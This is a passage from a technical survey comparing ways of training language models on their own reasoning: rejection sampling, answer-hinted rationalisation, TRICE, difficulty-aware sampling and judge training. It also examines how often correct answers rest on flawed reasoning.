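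They also asked 20 crowdworkers to rank rationales for questions that the model had answered correctly. The crowdworkers were 74% more likely to prefer STaR's rationales to the human-written ones from Rajani's collection. The human-written rationales are a weak baseline, because in a later version of that collection the same sentence about rivers and valleys appears over 400 times. The result also isn't evidence for rationalisation, because the STaR model in this test had trained without hints.

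### Hints or more samples

Zelikman and colleagues tried replacing hints with more sampling, drawing solutions at a higher temperature until one was right. At temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, this consistently produced worse models than training on greedy solutions alone. Higher temperatures produced many more solutions that reached the correct answer through wrong reasoning. On addition, the written working became nonsense and the model stopped improving. Sampling also takes more compute than a single hinted attempt.

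Yuan and colleagues and Singh and colleagues both got large gains from sampling at a temperature of 0.7, although Zelikman and colleagues had earlier rejected higher temperatures because of false positives. Singh and colleagues rejected rationalisation for the same reason. Neither Zelikman's group nor Singh's published its false-positive rates.

Differences in the models and tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. A CommonsenseQA question has five options, so a model that guesses at random will get at least one of ten attempts right 89% of the time, but a random guess at the numerical answer to a word problem is almost never right. The later models were also far stronger, since more than half of the samples from Yuan's LLaMA-7B were correct, whereas GPT-J solved about 3% of GSM8K problems before training. If a model seldom solves a problem by sound reasoning, lucky solutions make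 up a larger share of those that pass the check.

STaR's result is therefore weak evidence against temperature sampling for current models. Sampling is the better-supported method when answers can be checked and the model sometimes solves the problem. The case for hints is stronger for problems the model never solves.

### Training models to judge answers

Zelikman and colleagues warned that STaR would work poorly on tasks with a high chance of guessing right, such as yes-or-no decisions, because so many bad rationales would pass. Choosing the better of two responses is such a task. Developers train language models to make this choice so that these "judges" can score responses in training, including responses that no automatic check can mark. A judge writes a short assessment before its verdict, so training it requires rationales too.

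Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, compared the two methods for training LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct as a judge. For rejection sampling, the model read two responses, wrote an assessment and chose the better one, and the researchers kept the assessments whose verdict matched the recorded preference. For rationalisation, they told the model which response was better and asked it to explain why. They then trained both judges with the same loss.

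The researchers ran the experiment on two collections of response pairs: UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions, and UltraInteract, which covers mathematics, code and logic. They divided each collection into three parts and used one part per round. They tested the judges on held-out pairs from the same collection and on RewardBench, a test that covers chat, reasoning and safety. The figures below are the percentages of pairs the judges got right, taking the majority vote over 32 samples as the verdict.

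| Method | Round | UltraFeedback, held-out pairs | UltraFeedback judge on RewardBench | UltraInteract, held-out pairs | UltraInteract judge on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 1 | 68.6 | 77.3 | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| Rejection sampling | 3 | 67.4 | 77.1 | 80.1 | 72.0 |
| Rationalisation | 1 | 73.1 | 75.8 | 85.1 | 68.6 |
| Rationalisation | 3 | 73.2 | 69.5 | 90.8 | 58.2 |

Rationalisation clearly did better on pairs like those in the training data and worse on RewardBench, and the loss on RewardBench grew with every round. After three rounds on UltraInteract, the rationalisation judge was right on 90.8% of held-out pairs but only 58.2% of RewardBench pairs, where chance is about 50%. The untrained model did better on RewardBench than either final rationalisation judge.

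Mahan and colleagues suspect that the hinted rationales were too unlike what the model would write for itself, so it could learn to reproduce them on familiar material but wrote something different on new tasks. Another of their experiments gives this some support. After one round of training on assessments that GPT-4 had written without hints, the same model scored only 62.9% on UltraFeedback and 69.6% on RewardBench. Two further rounds on its own assessments raised these scores to 71.7% and 78.3%. Unfamiliar text can evidently hurt performance even without hints. But when a larger LLaMA model wrote the first round's assessments, the RewardBench score started at 77.1% and fell to 63.4% over the next two rounds, which the explanation doesn't predict.

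The two judges were also trained differently. The published settings appear to give the rationalisation judge a learning rate 20 times higher than the rejection-sampling judge's. A higher learning rate changes the model more at each step, which could by itself produce a closer fit to the training data and worse results elsewhere. The rationalisation judge also had an explanation for every pair, while rejection sampling discarded the pairs that the model judged wrongly. The experiment is the most direct comparison of the two methods, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the hint.

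A third judge, trained without hints, did well on both tests. Mahan and colleagues trained it with direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred text more probable relative to a rejected one. They used the model's correct assessments as the preferred texts and its wrong ones as the rejected texts. After three rounds on UltraInteract, the judge scored 90.2% on held-out pairs and 79.2% on RewardBench. For this task, also training on wrong assessments seems to improve on plain rejection sampling more than rationalisation does.

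Developers can also combine hinted and unhinted data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, did this for DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter judge that writes its own criteria, assesses each response against them and gives scores from 1 to 10. They sampled several assessments per query without a hint, discarded the wrong ones, and dropped the queries that the model always judged correctly. Because some queries had no correct assessment within the sampling budget, the team also sampled one assessment per query with the best response named in the prompt, and kept it if its scores agreed with the hint.

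The judge's average score over several tests was:

- 66.1 with neither kind of data
- 67.4 with only the hinted assessments
- 68.0 with only the unhinted assessments
- 68.8 with both

Adding either kind of data to the other improved results, and the unhinted data helped slightly more. But each query had only one hinted sample and several unhinted ones, so the comparison is weak evidence about the quality of a single assessment. Liu and colleagues noticed that hinted assessments sometimes took shortcuts to the verdict, especially on reasoning tasks. They then trained the judge with reinforcement learning, which raised its score to 69.9. Reinforcement learning without either kind of data reached 68.7, so most of the benefit did not depend on that data.

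### Answers that no program can check

STaR used hints to recover problems on which the model's answers had failed a check. Much of the current interest in rationalisation concerns tasks with no such check. A short story prompt, for example, has many good responses, and a newly sampled story won't match the reference even if it is better. The same is true of essays, business documents, personal advice and most requests to a chatbot. Developers who keep only the samples that match a reference will have none left, and skipping the check leaves the samples unfiltered. But developers often have good finished responses, and can ask a model to write the reasoning that might have preceded them.

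Peng and colleagues use this kind of data. They took 100,000 requests from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and had Qwen3-Max write polished responses. Another large model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, then read each request and response and wrote the missing reasoning. Because the "answer" in its prompt was a complete response rather than a number or a letter, the second model had far more to copy.

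Rejection sampling is still possible here if a model judges the responses instead of checking their answers. On a subset of 16,000 requests, Peng and colleagues compared plain rationalisation with sampling three reasoned responses from Qwen3-Max-Preview and keeping the one that the same model judged best. Training on the selected responses gave a score of 46.7 on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, compared with 45.2 for a single unselected response and 44.0 for plain rationalisation. With Kimi 2.5 as the teacher and evaluator, the corresponding scores were 39.2, 37.8 and 35.4. A strong model that can attempt the task from scratch therefore seems to be a better source of reasoning than plain rationalisation, even when there is no answer to check.

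Peng and colleagues attribute the weakness to how seeing the answer influences the writing, an effect they measure in several ways. The scores rose to 48.2 and 39.6 when the model writing the reasoning first outlined the kinds of step needed, without the content of the response. Rationalisation can therefore compete with sampling on such tasks, but it needs more than an instruction to explain the response.

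Another solution is to score the rationale by how well it predicts the known response. Wang, Que and colleagues (2025) did this for writing tasks in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*. Their sources included stories from a Reddit forum for writing prompts, classic books from Project Gutenberg and existing collections of chatbot responses. The books had no prompts, so GPT-4o wrote a plausible request for each one from its opening paragraphs.

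For a request $x$ and a finished text $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, they looked for a plan $z$ with low perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x, z) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, z, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

Perplexity is low when a model, given the request and the plan, assigns high probability to each next word of the text. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote a first plan, then went through it one segment at a time and proposed more detailed replacements. At each step, the search kept whichever version gave the lowest perplexity, including the original, so perplexity never rose. The search ended when perplexity reached a target or after a set number of rounds.

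A plan that quotes the whole story would make the story very easy to predict, so low perplexity alone doesn't make a plan good. The researchers therefore told the model not to copy from the text. They also asked it to include phrases such as "Hmm" and "Wait", to make the plans look like real deliberation. They later removed rationales that were repetitive or that still contained deliberation in their last tenth.

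This produced 20,000 rationales for 16,000 requests. Wang and colleagues mixed them with public reasoning data on mathematics, code and science, and fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B-Base. The resulting model, DeepWriter-8B, averaged 71.8 across the six domains of WritingBench, compared with 75.7 for GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024. Training on the first plans without the search lowered the average to 68.0. Leaving out the requested "Hmm" and "Wait" phrases lowered the score for literature and arts from 70.6 to 62.0. Another language model scored the outputs in all of these tests.

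Without any of the new data, the average fell to 62.7. This drop is limited evidence for the rationales, because that version also lacked the 16,000 requests and their finished texts. A fairer control would train on the same stories and essays without the reasoning. Without that control, we can't say how much of the improvement came from the reverse-engineered plans and how much from training on good writing.

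Expert solutions in mathematics often leave out how anyone thought of them. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026) proposes that recovering the idea behind a known solution is generally easier than discovering it from the problem alone. During training, the model reads a problem and its solution and proposes several ideas. It then tries to solve the problem with each idea, and a verifier, such as the proof checker Lean, marks the attempts. An idea scores well if it leads to solutions that pass, so the verifier checks new attempts instead of a rationale that already contains the answer. The paper notes that a high score doesn't prove an idea was useful, since the model could ignore it and solve the problem unaided. It also calls for comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning on similar amounts of data and computation. Such a control would have made STaR's results much easier to interpret.

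## What each method samples from, and which problems it reaches

Rejection sampling and rationalisation can start from the same question and answer, but they draw rationales from different probability distributions. The distribution affects how much of the training data is sound reasoning rather than guesswork, and determines which problems contribute any data.

### What the answer check selects

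A model that sees only the question $x$ writes a rationale $r$ with probability $p(r \mid x)$, then gives the correct answer $y$ with probability $p(y \mid x, r)$. The check keeps the solution if the answer is $y$. By Bayes' rule, the rationales that remain have the distribution

$$p(r \mid x, y) = \frac{p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

which statisticians call the posterior. The denominator is the pass rate, the probability that a single attempt ends in the right answer. Computing it exactly would mean adding up every rationale the model could write. Developers don't need to, because sampling and discarding already gives them rationales in the right proportions. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* derives the procedure as rejection sampling in the original statistical sense, with $p(y \mid x, r)$ as the probability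 of accepting a draw.

A long rationale usually settles the answer before the model states it, so $p(y \mid x, r)$ is close to 0 or 1. The check then removes the rationales that lead to a different answer and leaves the rest in the proportions the model wrote them. In the pencil example, five solutions multiplied and one added, and the check keeps that five-to-one ratio. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) proves a similar result for an idealised form of reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards. Training makes correct solutions more probable as a group, but their probabilities relative to each other stay the same.

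### What a hinted model writes

A model with the answer in its prompt samples from a different distribution, $q(r \mid x, \text{hint } y)$. Unlike the posterior, which depends on what the model writes without the hint, $q$ depends on how the model continues a prompt that already contains an answer. The model probably learned to do this from textbook solutions, answer keys and other text whose writers knew the result. The two distributions are not guaranteed to match.

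Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, treat the rationale as a hidden variable that connects question and answer. Their analysis, slightly rearranged, shows what training on hinted rationales can achieve:

$$\mathbb{E}_{r \sim q}\big[\log p_\theta(r, y \mid x)\big] = \log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p_\theta(r \mid x, y)\big) - H(q)$$

Fine-tuning on hinted rationales increases the left side. On the right, the KL divergence measures how far $q$ is from the model's own posterior, and is zero only if they are identical. $H(q)$ is the entropy of the hinted rationales, which stays constant during fine-tuning because the developers have already collected them. The loss can therefore improve because the model has become more likely to reach the answer, or only because its correct solutions have become more like the hinted ones, without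 the model solving any more problems.

### A worked example

Suppose a model that isn't shown the answer to a problem reasons soundly in 4% of its attempts, and those attempts always reach the right answer. In another 10% it guesses, and one guess in five is right. The remaining 86% of attempts are wrong. The pass rate is $0.04 + 0.10 \times 0.2 = 0.06$, so developers need about 17 samples for each solution they keep, and two thirds of the kept solutions are sound.

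When the prompt includes the answer, the same model writes a sound rationale 30% of the time and merely asserts the answer the other 70%. Both kinds of output always pass the check.

| Per 100 samples | Unhinted, written | Unhinted, kept | Hinted, kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 30 |
| Guessed or merely asserted | 10 | 2 | 70 |
| Other wrong attempts | 86 | 0 | 0 |
| Sound share of kept solutions | – | 67% | 30% |

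The hinted model writes 7.5 times as many sound rationales per sample as the unhinted model, but the answer check can't separate them from rationales that only assert the answer. Drawing more unhinted samples gives more solutions, both sound and unsound, and the sound share stays at two thirds.

### Correcting the difference with weights

In principle, developers can use hinted samples and still train on the posterior, by giving each rationale the weight

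$$w(r) = \frac{p(r, y \mid x)}{q(r \mid x, \text{hint } y)}$$

In the example, we can treat sound rationales as one kind of text and guesses and assertions as another. Each sound rationale gets a weight of $0.04/0.30 \approx 0.133$, and each guess or assertion gets $0.02/0.70 \approx 0.029$. The 30 sound rationales then have a total weight of 4 and the other 70 texts a total of 2, so sound rationales again make up two thirds of the weight. The average weight is 0.06, the same as the pass rate.

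This correction rarely works for long text, because the weight is a product of one ratio per token. If two rationales have 1,000 tokens each, and the unhinted probability of each token is 99% of the hinted one in the first rationale and 98% in the second, their weights are about $4 \times 10^{-5}$ and $2 \times 10^{-9}$. The first then counts about 25,000 times as much as the second. In a batch of such rationales, a single one can get nearly all the weight.

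Zhou and colleagues therefore replace the product with its geometric mean, which in this example gives 0.99 and 0.98. This stops one rationale from dominating but introduces some bias. It also makes the weights nearly equal, so little of the correction remains. To compensate, they multiply each weight by the share of correct answers that the unhinted model gives after reading the rationale. They also train the hinted model to reproduce the unhinted model's correct rationales, which moves $q$ towards the posterior. This training needs correct unhinted solutions, so on a problem with none, it can help only through what the hinted model learns from other problems.

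In *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) trained both a model and its hinted counterpart with the full weights, and the rationales sometimes shrank to nothing. A rationale's weight is a product of per-token ratios, most of them below one, so each extra token tends to lower the weight and training favours short rationales. Careful tuning could prevent this, but then the hinted model learned to write what the unhinted model would have written and add the right answer at the end. In one problem, a man buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150%. The hinted model calculated a loss of $10,000 and then gave the correct answer, a profit of $70,000.

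### Policy gradient and expectation–maximisation

STaR and ReST-EM both train on correct solutions, but their developers derived them from different theories. Zelikman and colleagues describe STaR without hints as an approximate policy-gradient method, a kind of reinforcement learning that adjusts a model's weights to increase its expected reward. The objective is the expected number of training questions that the model answers correctly:

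$$J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\hat r_i, \hat y_i \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i)}\big[\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)\big]$$

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\hat r_i, \hat y_i \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i)}\big[\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\hat r_i, \hat y_i \mid x_i)\big]$$

Rejection sampling is a special case of REINFORCE in which each sample is weighted by the indicator $\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. This result doesn't cover hinted rationales, because they aren't sampled from $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i)$.

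Singh and colleagues derive ReST-EM from expectation–maximisation, a procedure for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. In their case, the hidden part is a solution that would earn the reward. With right-or-wrong rewards, each round has two steps:

- **Expectation:** find the distribution of successful solutions under the current weights $\theta_t$, which is the posterior $p_{\theta_t}(r \mid x, y)$. Sampling and checking does this approximately.
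- **Maximisation:** choose new weights that make those solutions as probable as possible. Fine-tuning does this approximately.

If both steps of expectation–maximisation were exact, the log-probability of the correct training answers could never fall from one round to the next. That guarantee doesn't extend to new problems, and ReST-EM's test accuracy on APPS fell in its second round. A policy gradient strictly needs fresh samples after every update, so STaR only approximates one when it takes repeated training steps on the same set of rationales. Expectation–maximisation allows these repeated steps.

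Several common practical choices depart from the posterior:

- **Greedy decoding**, which STaR uses, produces one rationale per question. If a model solves a question in 40% of its samples, greedy decoding still either solves it or fails, and shows nothing of the other ways in which the model might have solved it.
- **A temperature below 1** favours rationales that were already probable. So does restricting each draw to the 40 most probable tokens, as Singh's group did.
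- **Deduplication** makes rare methods count as much as common ones. In the pencil example, it would leave one multiplication and one addition, and raise the share of wrong reasoning from a sixth to a half.
- **A cap on solutions per question** leaves the mix within a question unchanged on average if developers choose at random, but changes how much each question counts. Choosing the shortest solutions changes the mix as well.

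Some of these departures are useful, and a cap in particular reduces the imbalance between easy and hard questions.

### How much a hard question counts

That imbalance comes from the objective. Write $g$ for the average gradient over a question's correct solutions. A theorem in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that $g$ is exactly the gradient of $\log p(y \mid x)$. The gradient of the pass rate itself is smaller by a factor of $p(y \mid x)$:

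$$\nabla p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\, g$$

An objective that adds up pass rates, like STaR's, gives a question with a 6% pass rate a fifteenth of the weight of one with a 90% pass rate. Pooling all correct samples into one dataset has the same effect. Zhou and colleagues find a similar implicit weighting by accuracy in rejection sampling and GRPO.

Averaging over the correct solutions to each question, instead of pooling them, removes most of this bias. With $N$ samples per question, the expected contribution becomes

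$$\big(1 - (1 - p)^N\big)\, g$$

where $p$ is the pass rate and the factor in front is the chance of at least one success. At $p = 0.06$ and $N = 8$, that factor is 0.39. Pooling would give 0.06, and the full log-likelihood would give 1. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* builds a training method on this change, dividing by the number of successes instead of the number of samples. In its mathematics experiments, the method was up to 20 times as sample-efficient as GRPO at test time, given a perfect checker to pick out the correct answers. When all $N$ samples fail there is nothing to average, so the question still contributes nothing.

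### TRICE: keeping the last correct rationale

Phan and colleagues wanted to maximise the log-likelihood without drawing many samples for every question at each step. Their method, TRICE, keeps one rationale per question in memory and works as follows:

1. Fill the memory with one rationale for each question, usually from a model that can see the answer.
2. Take a batch of questions and sample one new rationale for each from the current model, without the answer.
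3. If the new rationale reaches the correct answer, store it in place of the old one. Otherwise keep the old one.
4. Train on the stored rationales that are correct, and return to step 2.

The sequence of stored rationales for a question is a Markov chain, a random process in which each state depends only on the one before. The replacement rule comes from the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which accepts a new rationale $\tilde r$ over the old $r$ with probability

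$$\min\left\{1, \frac{p(y \mid x, \tilde r)}{p(y \mid x, r)}\right\}$$

If each rationale fully determines its answer and the old rationale was correct, this probability is 1 for a correct new rationale and 0 for a wrong one. If the model stayed fixed, every accepted rationale would be an exact draw from the posterior, as in rejection sampling. In practice, the model changes while the old rationale is in memory. At a pass rate of $p$, the old rationale stays there for an average of $1/p$ visits to the question, which is about 17 visits at 6% and 1,000 at 0.1%.

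A hard question therefore gets full weight each time it is sampled, as long as its memory contains a correct rationale. That rationale may be an old one that the model wrote with a hint, and it stays in memory until the model solves the question without a hint.

TRICE also trains on incorrect rationales. When a new rationale is wrong, the update lowers its probability, and this effect is stronger when the model's overall pass rate is higher. When a new rationale is correct, the update shrinks by the same proportion. This correction (a control variate) reduces noise in the updates without changing their average direction.

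Phan's group tested TRICE with Google's PaLM 2-M on GSM8K and on 27 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. They used prompt tuning, which adjusts a short sequence of input vectors placed before the question and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The figures are percentages of test questions answered correctly with greedy decoding.

| Method | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only, no rationales | 70.4 | 19.4 |
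| Human-written rationales | – | 58.6 |
| STaR | 62.0 | 53.5 |
| Rejection sampling, four samples per question | 64.6 | 77.9 |
| TRICE without the correction | 67.8 | 72.8 |
| TRICE | 72.8 | 74.7 |

TRICE scored 10.8 points higher than STaR on BIG-Bench Hard and 21.2 points higher on GSM8K. By the end of training, it had found a correct rationale for 98.8% of the GSM8K training questions, compared with 80.2% for STaR. The researchers attribute the gap to STaR's objective, under which hard questions contribute little, and to its long training on a fixed set of rationales. On 19 of the 27 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, STaR's final loss was so low that the model must have memorised its rationales almost word for word. Greedy decoding then reproduced them in the next round, and questions without a rationale still had none. Most of these tasks had only 150 training questions, so the problem would probably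 be milder on a larger set.

The evidence against plain rejection sampling is weaker. It scored lower than TRICE on BIG-Bench Hard but 3.2 points higher on GSM8K, although Phan and colleagues conclude that TRICE outperforms it. TRICE's lead on BIG-Bench Hard also depends on the correction for wrong samples, which adds 5 points. Over a third of that gain comes from one task, a puzzle about who is lying, where accuracy rose from 51% to 99%.

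On GSM8K, TRICE started its memory with unhinted rationales, because hinted ones had slowed training and worsened results. It therefore reached its 98.8% without hints. It visited each question about 86 times over the run, which is enough to find a correct rationale for most questions with a pass rate of a few per cent.

### How many samples a problem needs

The chance of getting at least one correct solution from $k$ independent samples is

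$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Averaging this over all the training problems gives the expected coverage. The problem in the worked example has a pass rate of 6%, so eight samples include a passing solution 39% of the time and 64 samples do 98% of the time. At a pass rate of 0.1%, 64 samples include one only 6% of the time, and reaching 98% would take about 3,900 samples. These figures count every solution that passes, including unsound ones. For the worked example, the chance that 64 samples include a sound solution is 93%.

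Drawing the same number of samples for every question therefore neglects the hard ones. In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found this in part of MetaMathQA, a widely used training set that contains GPT-3.5's solutions to the MATH questions. That part had no solution for 51.1% of the questions in the hardest of five levels. This level has the most questions in MATH but accounted for only 10.5% of the solutions.

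A small model could produce many of the missing solutions. DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, solved 90% of a set of 500 MATH test problems at least once in a little over 100 samples each. With enough samples, it solved more than 99%.

Tong's group used this model to test two ways of giving hard questions more attempts. "Uniform" keeps sampling until every question has 40 correct solutions. "Prop2Diff" collects correct solutions in proportion to the share of attempts that fail, with up to 192 for the hardest questions and at least one for the easiest. Both stop at a maximum number of attempts per question. The group compared them with ordinary rejection sampling from the same model, using about 590,000 solutions per method. The figures are average percentages over six mathematics tests.

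| Fine-tuned model | Equal sampling | Uniform | Prop2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |

The two weaker models gained 4.5 points from Prop2Diff, and the stronger ones gained about one point. Tong and colleagues suspect that the stronger models had already learned most of what they could from these questions. Prop2Diff slightly lowered accuracy on GSM8K for all four models, as expected when easy questions get fewer solutions.

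Adding one correct solution for each hard question to the ordinary dataset didn't noticeably improve results on MATH. Keeping only one solution per problem may therefore not be enough for hard questions.

The datasets are equal in size, but difficulty-aware sampling took more computing. It made about 150 million attempts, which took the equivalent of 160 days on one A100 processor. Tong's group point out that developers can reuse the dataset for many models, and that covering 85–90% of the questions instead of 95% might work nearly as well with much less computing.

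### When to stop sampling

GVM-RAFT, the method proposed in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, redistributes a fixed budget during training. It first draws a few samples per question to estimate the pass rate $p_i$ and the typical size $G_i$ of the gradient from a correct solution. The noise that question $i$ adds to the training update is at most about $G_i^2/(p_i n_i)$, where $n_i$ is the number of samples it gets. Minimising the total noise for a fixed total number of samples gives

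$$n_i \propto \frac{G_i}{\sqrt{p_i}}$$

If the gradients are equally large, a question with a 6% pass rate gets about three times as many samples as one with a 60% pass rate. By this rule, the allocation would keep growing as the pass rate approached zero, and questions with a wrong reference answer would use up the budget. GVM-RAFT therefore adds a penalty with two settings, $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

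$$n_i \propto \frac{G_i}{\sqrt{p_i + \alpha/p_i^{\beta - 1}}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\beta = 2$, for instance, a question with a 6% pass rate gets 2.8 times as many samples as one with a 60% pass rate, but a question with a 0.1% pass rate gets only 0.8 times as many as the 60% question. A question with no correct answer in the preliminary samples gets none.

In experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GVM-RAFT needed a quarter to a half as many training steps as RAFT++ with a fixed number of samples per question. Its final average over five tests was 39.6%, compared with 36.4% for RAFT++. GVM-RAFT also learned faster on the 7B model, but the final averages were almost identical, at 49.1% for both.

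DART-Math makes thousands of attempts at the hardest problems, while GVM-RAFT largely skips them. Much of this difference comes from their purposes. DART-Math builds a dataset once, from a fixed model, so any problem it skips stays out. GVM-RAFT re-estimates pass rates every ten steps, so it can return to a problem after training on others has made the model better at it.

### Problems with one repeated wrong answer

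In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct fails by sampling its solutions to problems in DeepMath, a collection of mathematics questions. The model almost always solved about 40% of the problems and almost always failed about 18%. Harder problems generally produced a wider range of wrong answers. On some of them, however, the model failed often and gave nearly the same wrong answer every time. The researchers attribute this to a systematic misunderstanding or a strong bias towards one solution.

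The coverage formula still applies to such problems, but the pass rate may be tiny. If a model misreads a condition in 999 attempts out of 1,000, then 64 samples will probably all contain the same misreading. A problem with scattered errors can have an equally low pass rate, but when the error is consistent, developers could correct it directly instead of waiting for a rare sample that avoids it.

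Deng's group proposed TrajFusion, which joins a few wrong solutions, short remarks that prompt the model to reconsider, and one correct solution into a single training example. With the smaller of two training sets, Llama3-8B averaged 34.0% over six tests, compared with 27.9% for ordinary rejection sampling. With the larger set, the gain was about 3 points.

This doesn't solve the issue of repeated wrong answers, though. The number of wrong solutions in an example grows with the number of distinct wrong answers, so a problem with one recurring wrong answer contributes few wrong solutions. If none of the 16 samples is correct, Deng and colleagues exclude the problem, because they have no correct solution to put at the end of the example.

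### Whether unsolved problems need hints

The problems that remain are the usual reason for rationalisation. The argument in Zelikman and colleagues depends on three premises:

1. A model that trains only on its own correct solutions gets nothing from a problem it never solves.
2. Drawing more samples won't produce a correct solution at an acceptable cost.
3. With the answer in view, the model can write a sound rationale for it.

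*Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) argues that when a question is too hard, rationales sampled without the answer often fail to reach it, and that sampling with the answer in view is more efficient. It adds that correct reasoning sampled without the answer can earn a low reward just because its final answer has a different form from the reference.

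Under rejection sampling, a problem the model has not solved provides no training data, but training on other problems can raise the pass rate on it until a sample succeeds. STaR without hints progressed this way from shorter sums to longer ones. Such progress can stall, so it weakens but does not refute the argument that rejection sampling cannot reach unsolved problems.

Many problems that developers would once have called unsolved can be solved within a practical sampling budget. A problem is called unsolved when none of a given number of samples is correct, so the label depends heavily on that number. By the coverage formula, a problem with a 6% pass rate looks unsolved most of the time with eight samples. DART-Math and TRICE both show that a moderate amount of extra sampling solves most problems in MATH and GSM8K. These datasets are fairly easy by current standards, and harder ones will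 leave more problems with pass rates too low for any sampling budget. Developers can also try a stronger model on those problems, so hints are strictly necessary only if no available model can solve them.

The remaining premise, that a model can justify an answer it couldn't find, is the weakest. It is plausible when the answer helps with the steps, since a proposed factorisation is easy to check by multiplying and a solution to an equation by substitution. But an answer usually contains far less information than a derivation. A choice among five options supplies about 2.3 bits, and a whole number between 1 and 1,000 supplies at most 10, while the missing argument may run to pages. A model that lacks the key idea is therefore unlikely to get it from the answer.

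Most of the experimental evidence supports this. Hints recovered only about 37 GSM8K problems for GPT-J, and they made TRICE perform worse on the same dataset. In preliminary experiments for GVM-RAFT, hinted models often wrote wrong reasoning followed by the correct answer. These results come from older or smaller models, and a stronger model may be able to justify more of the answers it can't find without a hint.

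The case for hints is stronger on hard problems with guessable answers, where exact draws from the posterior can be almost worthless. Suppose a model reasons soundly about a five-option question in 0.1% of its attempts and otherwise guesses at random. Its pass rate is about 20%, so eight samples will include a correct answer 83% of the time, and developers will usually count the question as covered. But only one in 200 kept solutions is sound. A hinted model that wrote sound rationales 30% of the time would be a far better source, although in the earlier example 30% was less than half the rate unhinted sampling achieved.

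## Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Rejection sampling and rationalisation both use a right answer as a sign of good reasoning. The sign is weaker in rationalisation, where the model can copy the answer from its prompt.

Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak (2024) tested the assumption on multiple-choice questions in *Self-Training Meets Consistency*. Llama 3 8B wrote 16 rationales for each question. The researchers then gave each rationale back to the model and asked, for each option separately, whether it was correct. The model did worse on these follow-up questions when the rationale had led to a wrong answer, and was much less likely to get all of them right. Rationales with right answers are therefore better on average, but the test doesn't measure how many of them are sound.

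### Easily guessed answers

Suppose a model reasons soundly in a share $s$ of its attempts, and always gets the right answer when it does. Its other attempts are flawed but still end in the right answer with probability $g$. The share of false positives among the solutions that pass the check is then

$$\frac{(1-s)\,g}{s + (1-s)\,g}$$

The table shows this share for four kinds of answer, if flawed attempts amount to random guesses.

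| Kind of answer | $g$ | False positives when 30% of attempts are sound | False positives when 2% are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.5 | 54% | 96% |
| One of five options | 0.2 | 32% | 91% |
| Whole number from 1 to 10 | 0.1 | 19% | 83% |
| Whole number from 0 to 999 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 5% |

Kawabata and Sugawara (2024), in *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, measured how often a model reaches right answers by wrong reasoning. They used StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several facts to answer, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Llama-2 7B, a small and now outdated model, gave the right answer in 59% of its solutions. GPT-4, with the relevant facts in its prompt, judged only 19% of those solutions valid. On a sample of 100, GPT-4's verdicts agreed fairly well with the researchers' own.

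These figures are close to what guessing would produce. About 11% of solutions had both a right answer and valid reasoning. If the model had guessed on the other 89% with a 50% chance of being right, it would have been right about 56% of the time overall, and 20% of its right answers would have had valid reasoning.

A model's accuracy on yes/no questions can improve even without training on reasoning. Li and Zhang (2026), in *K-STaR*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on questions and answers with no rationales. The model scored 84.6% on StrategyQA, compared with 81.1% after STaR. On GSM8K, where a guess is almost never right, training on answers alone lowered its accuracy from 42.3% to 11.8%, while STaR raised it to 44.5%.

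Only the steps of a proof are worth checking, because a proof has no separate answer. The question already contains the statement to prove, so any attempt can end with that statement and pass a check on its last line.

### Error rates in mathematics

Random guessing can't explain many false positives in mathematics, where most answers are numbers or expressions. They are common all the same.

In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process-based and Outcome-based Feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had people mark the steps of solutions to GSM8K problems. They trained one version of a 70-billion-parameter model on human-written solutions and another on its own solutions that reached the right answer, as in STaR without hints. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model, Qwen3-32B, mark the steps of solutions to problems from DAPO-Math, a set for reinforcement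 learning. They counted a solution with the right answer as flawed if at least one step was logically invalid.

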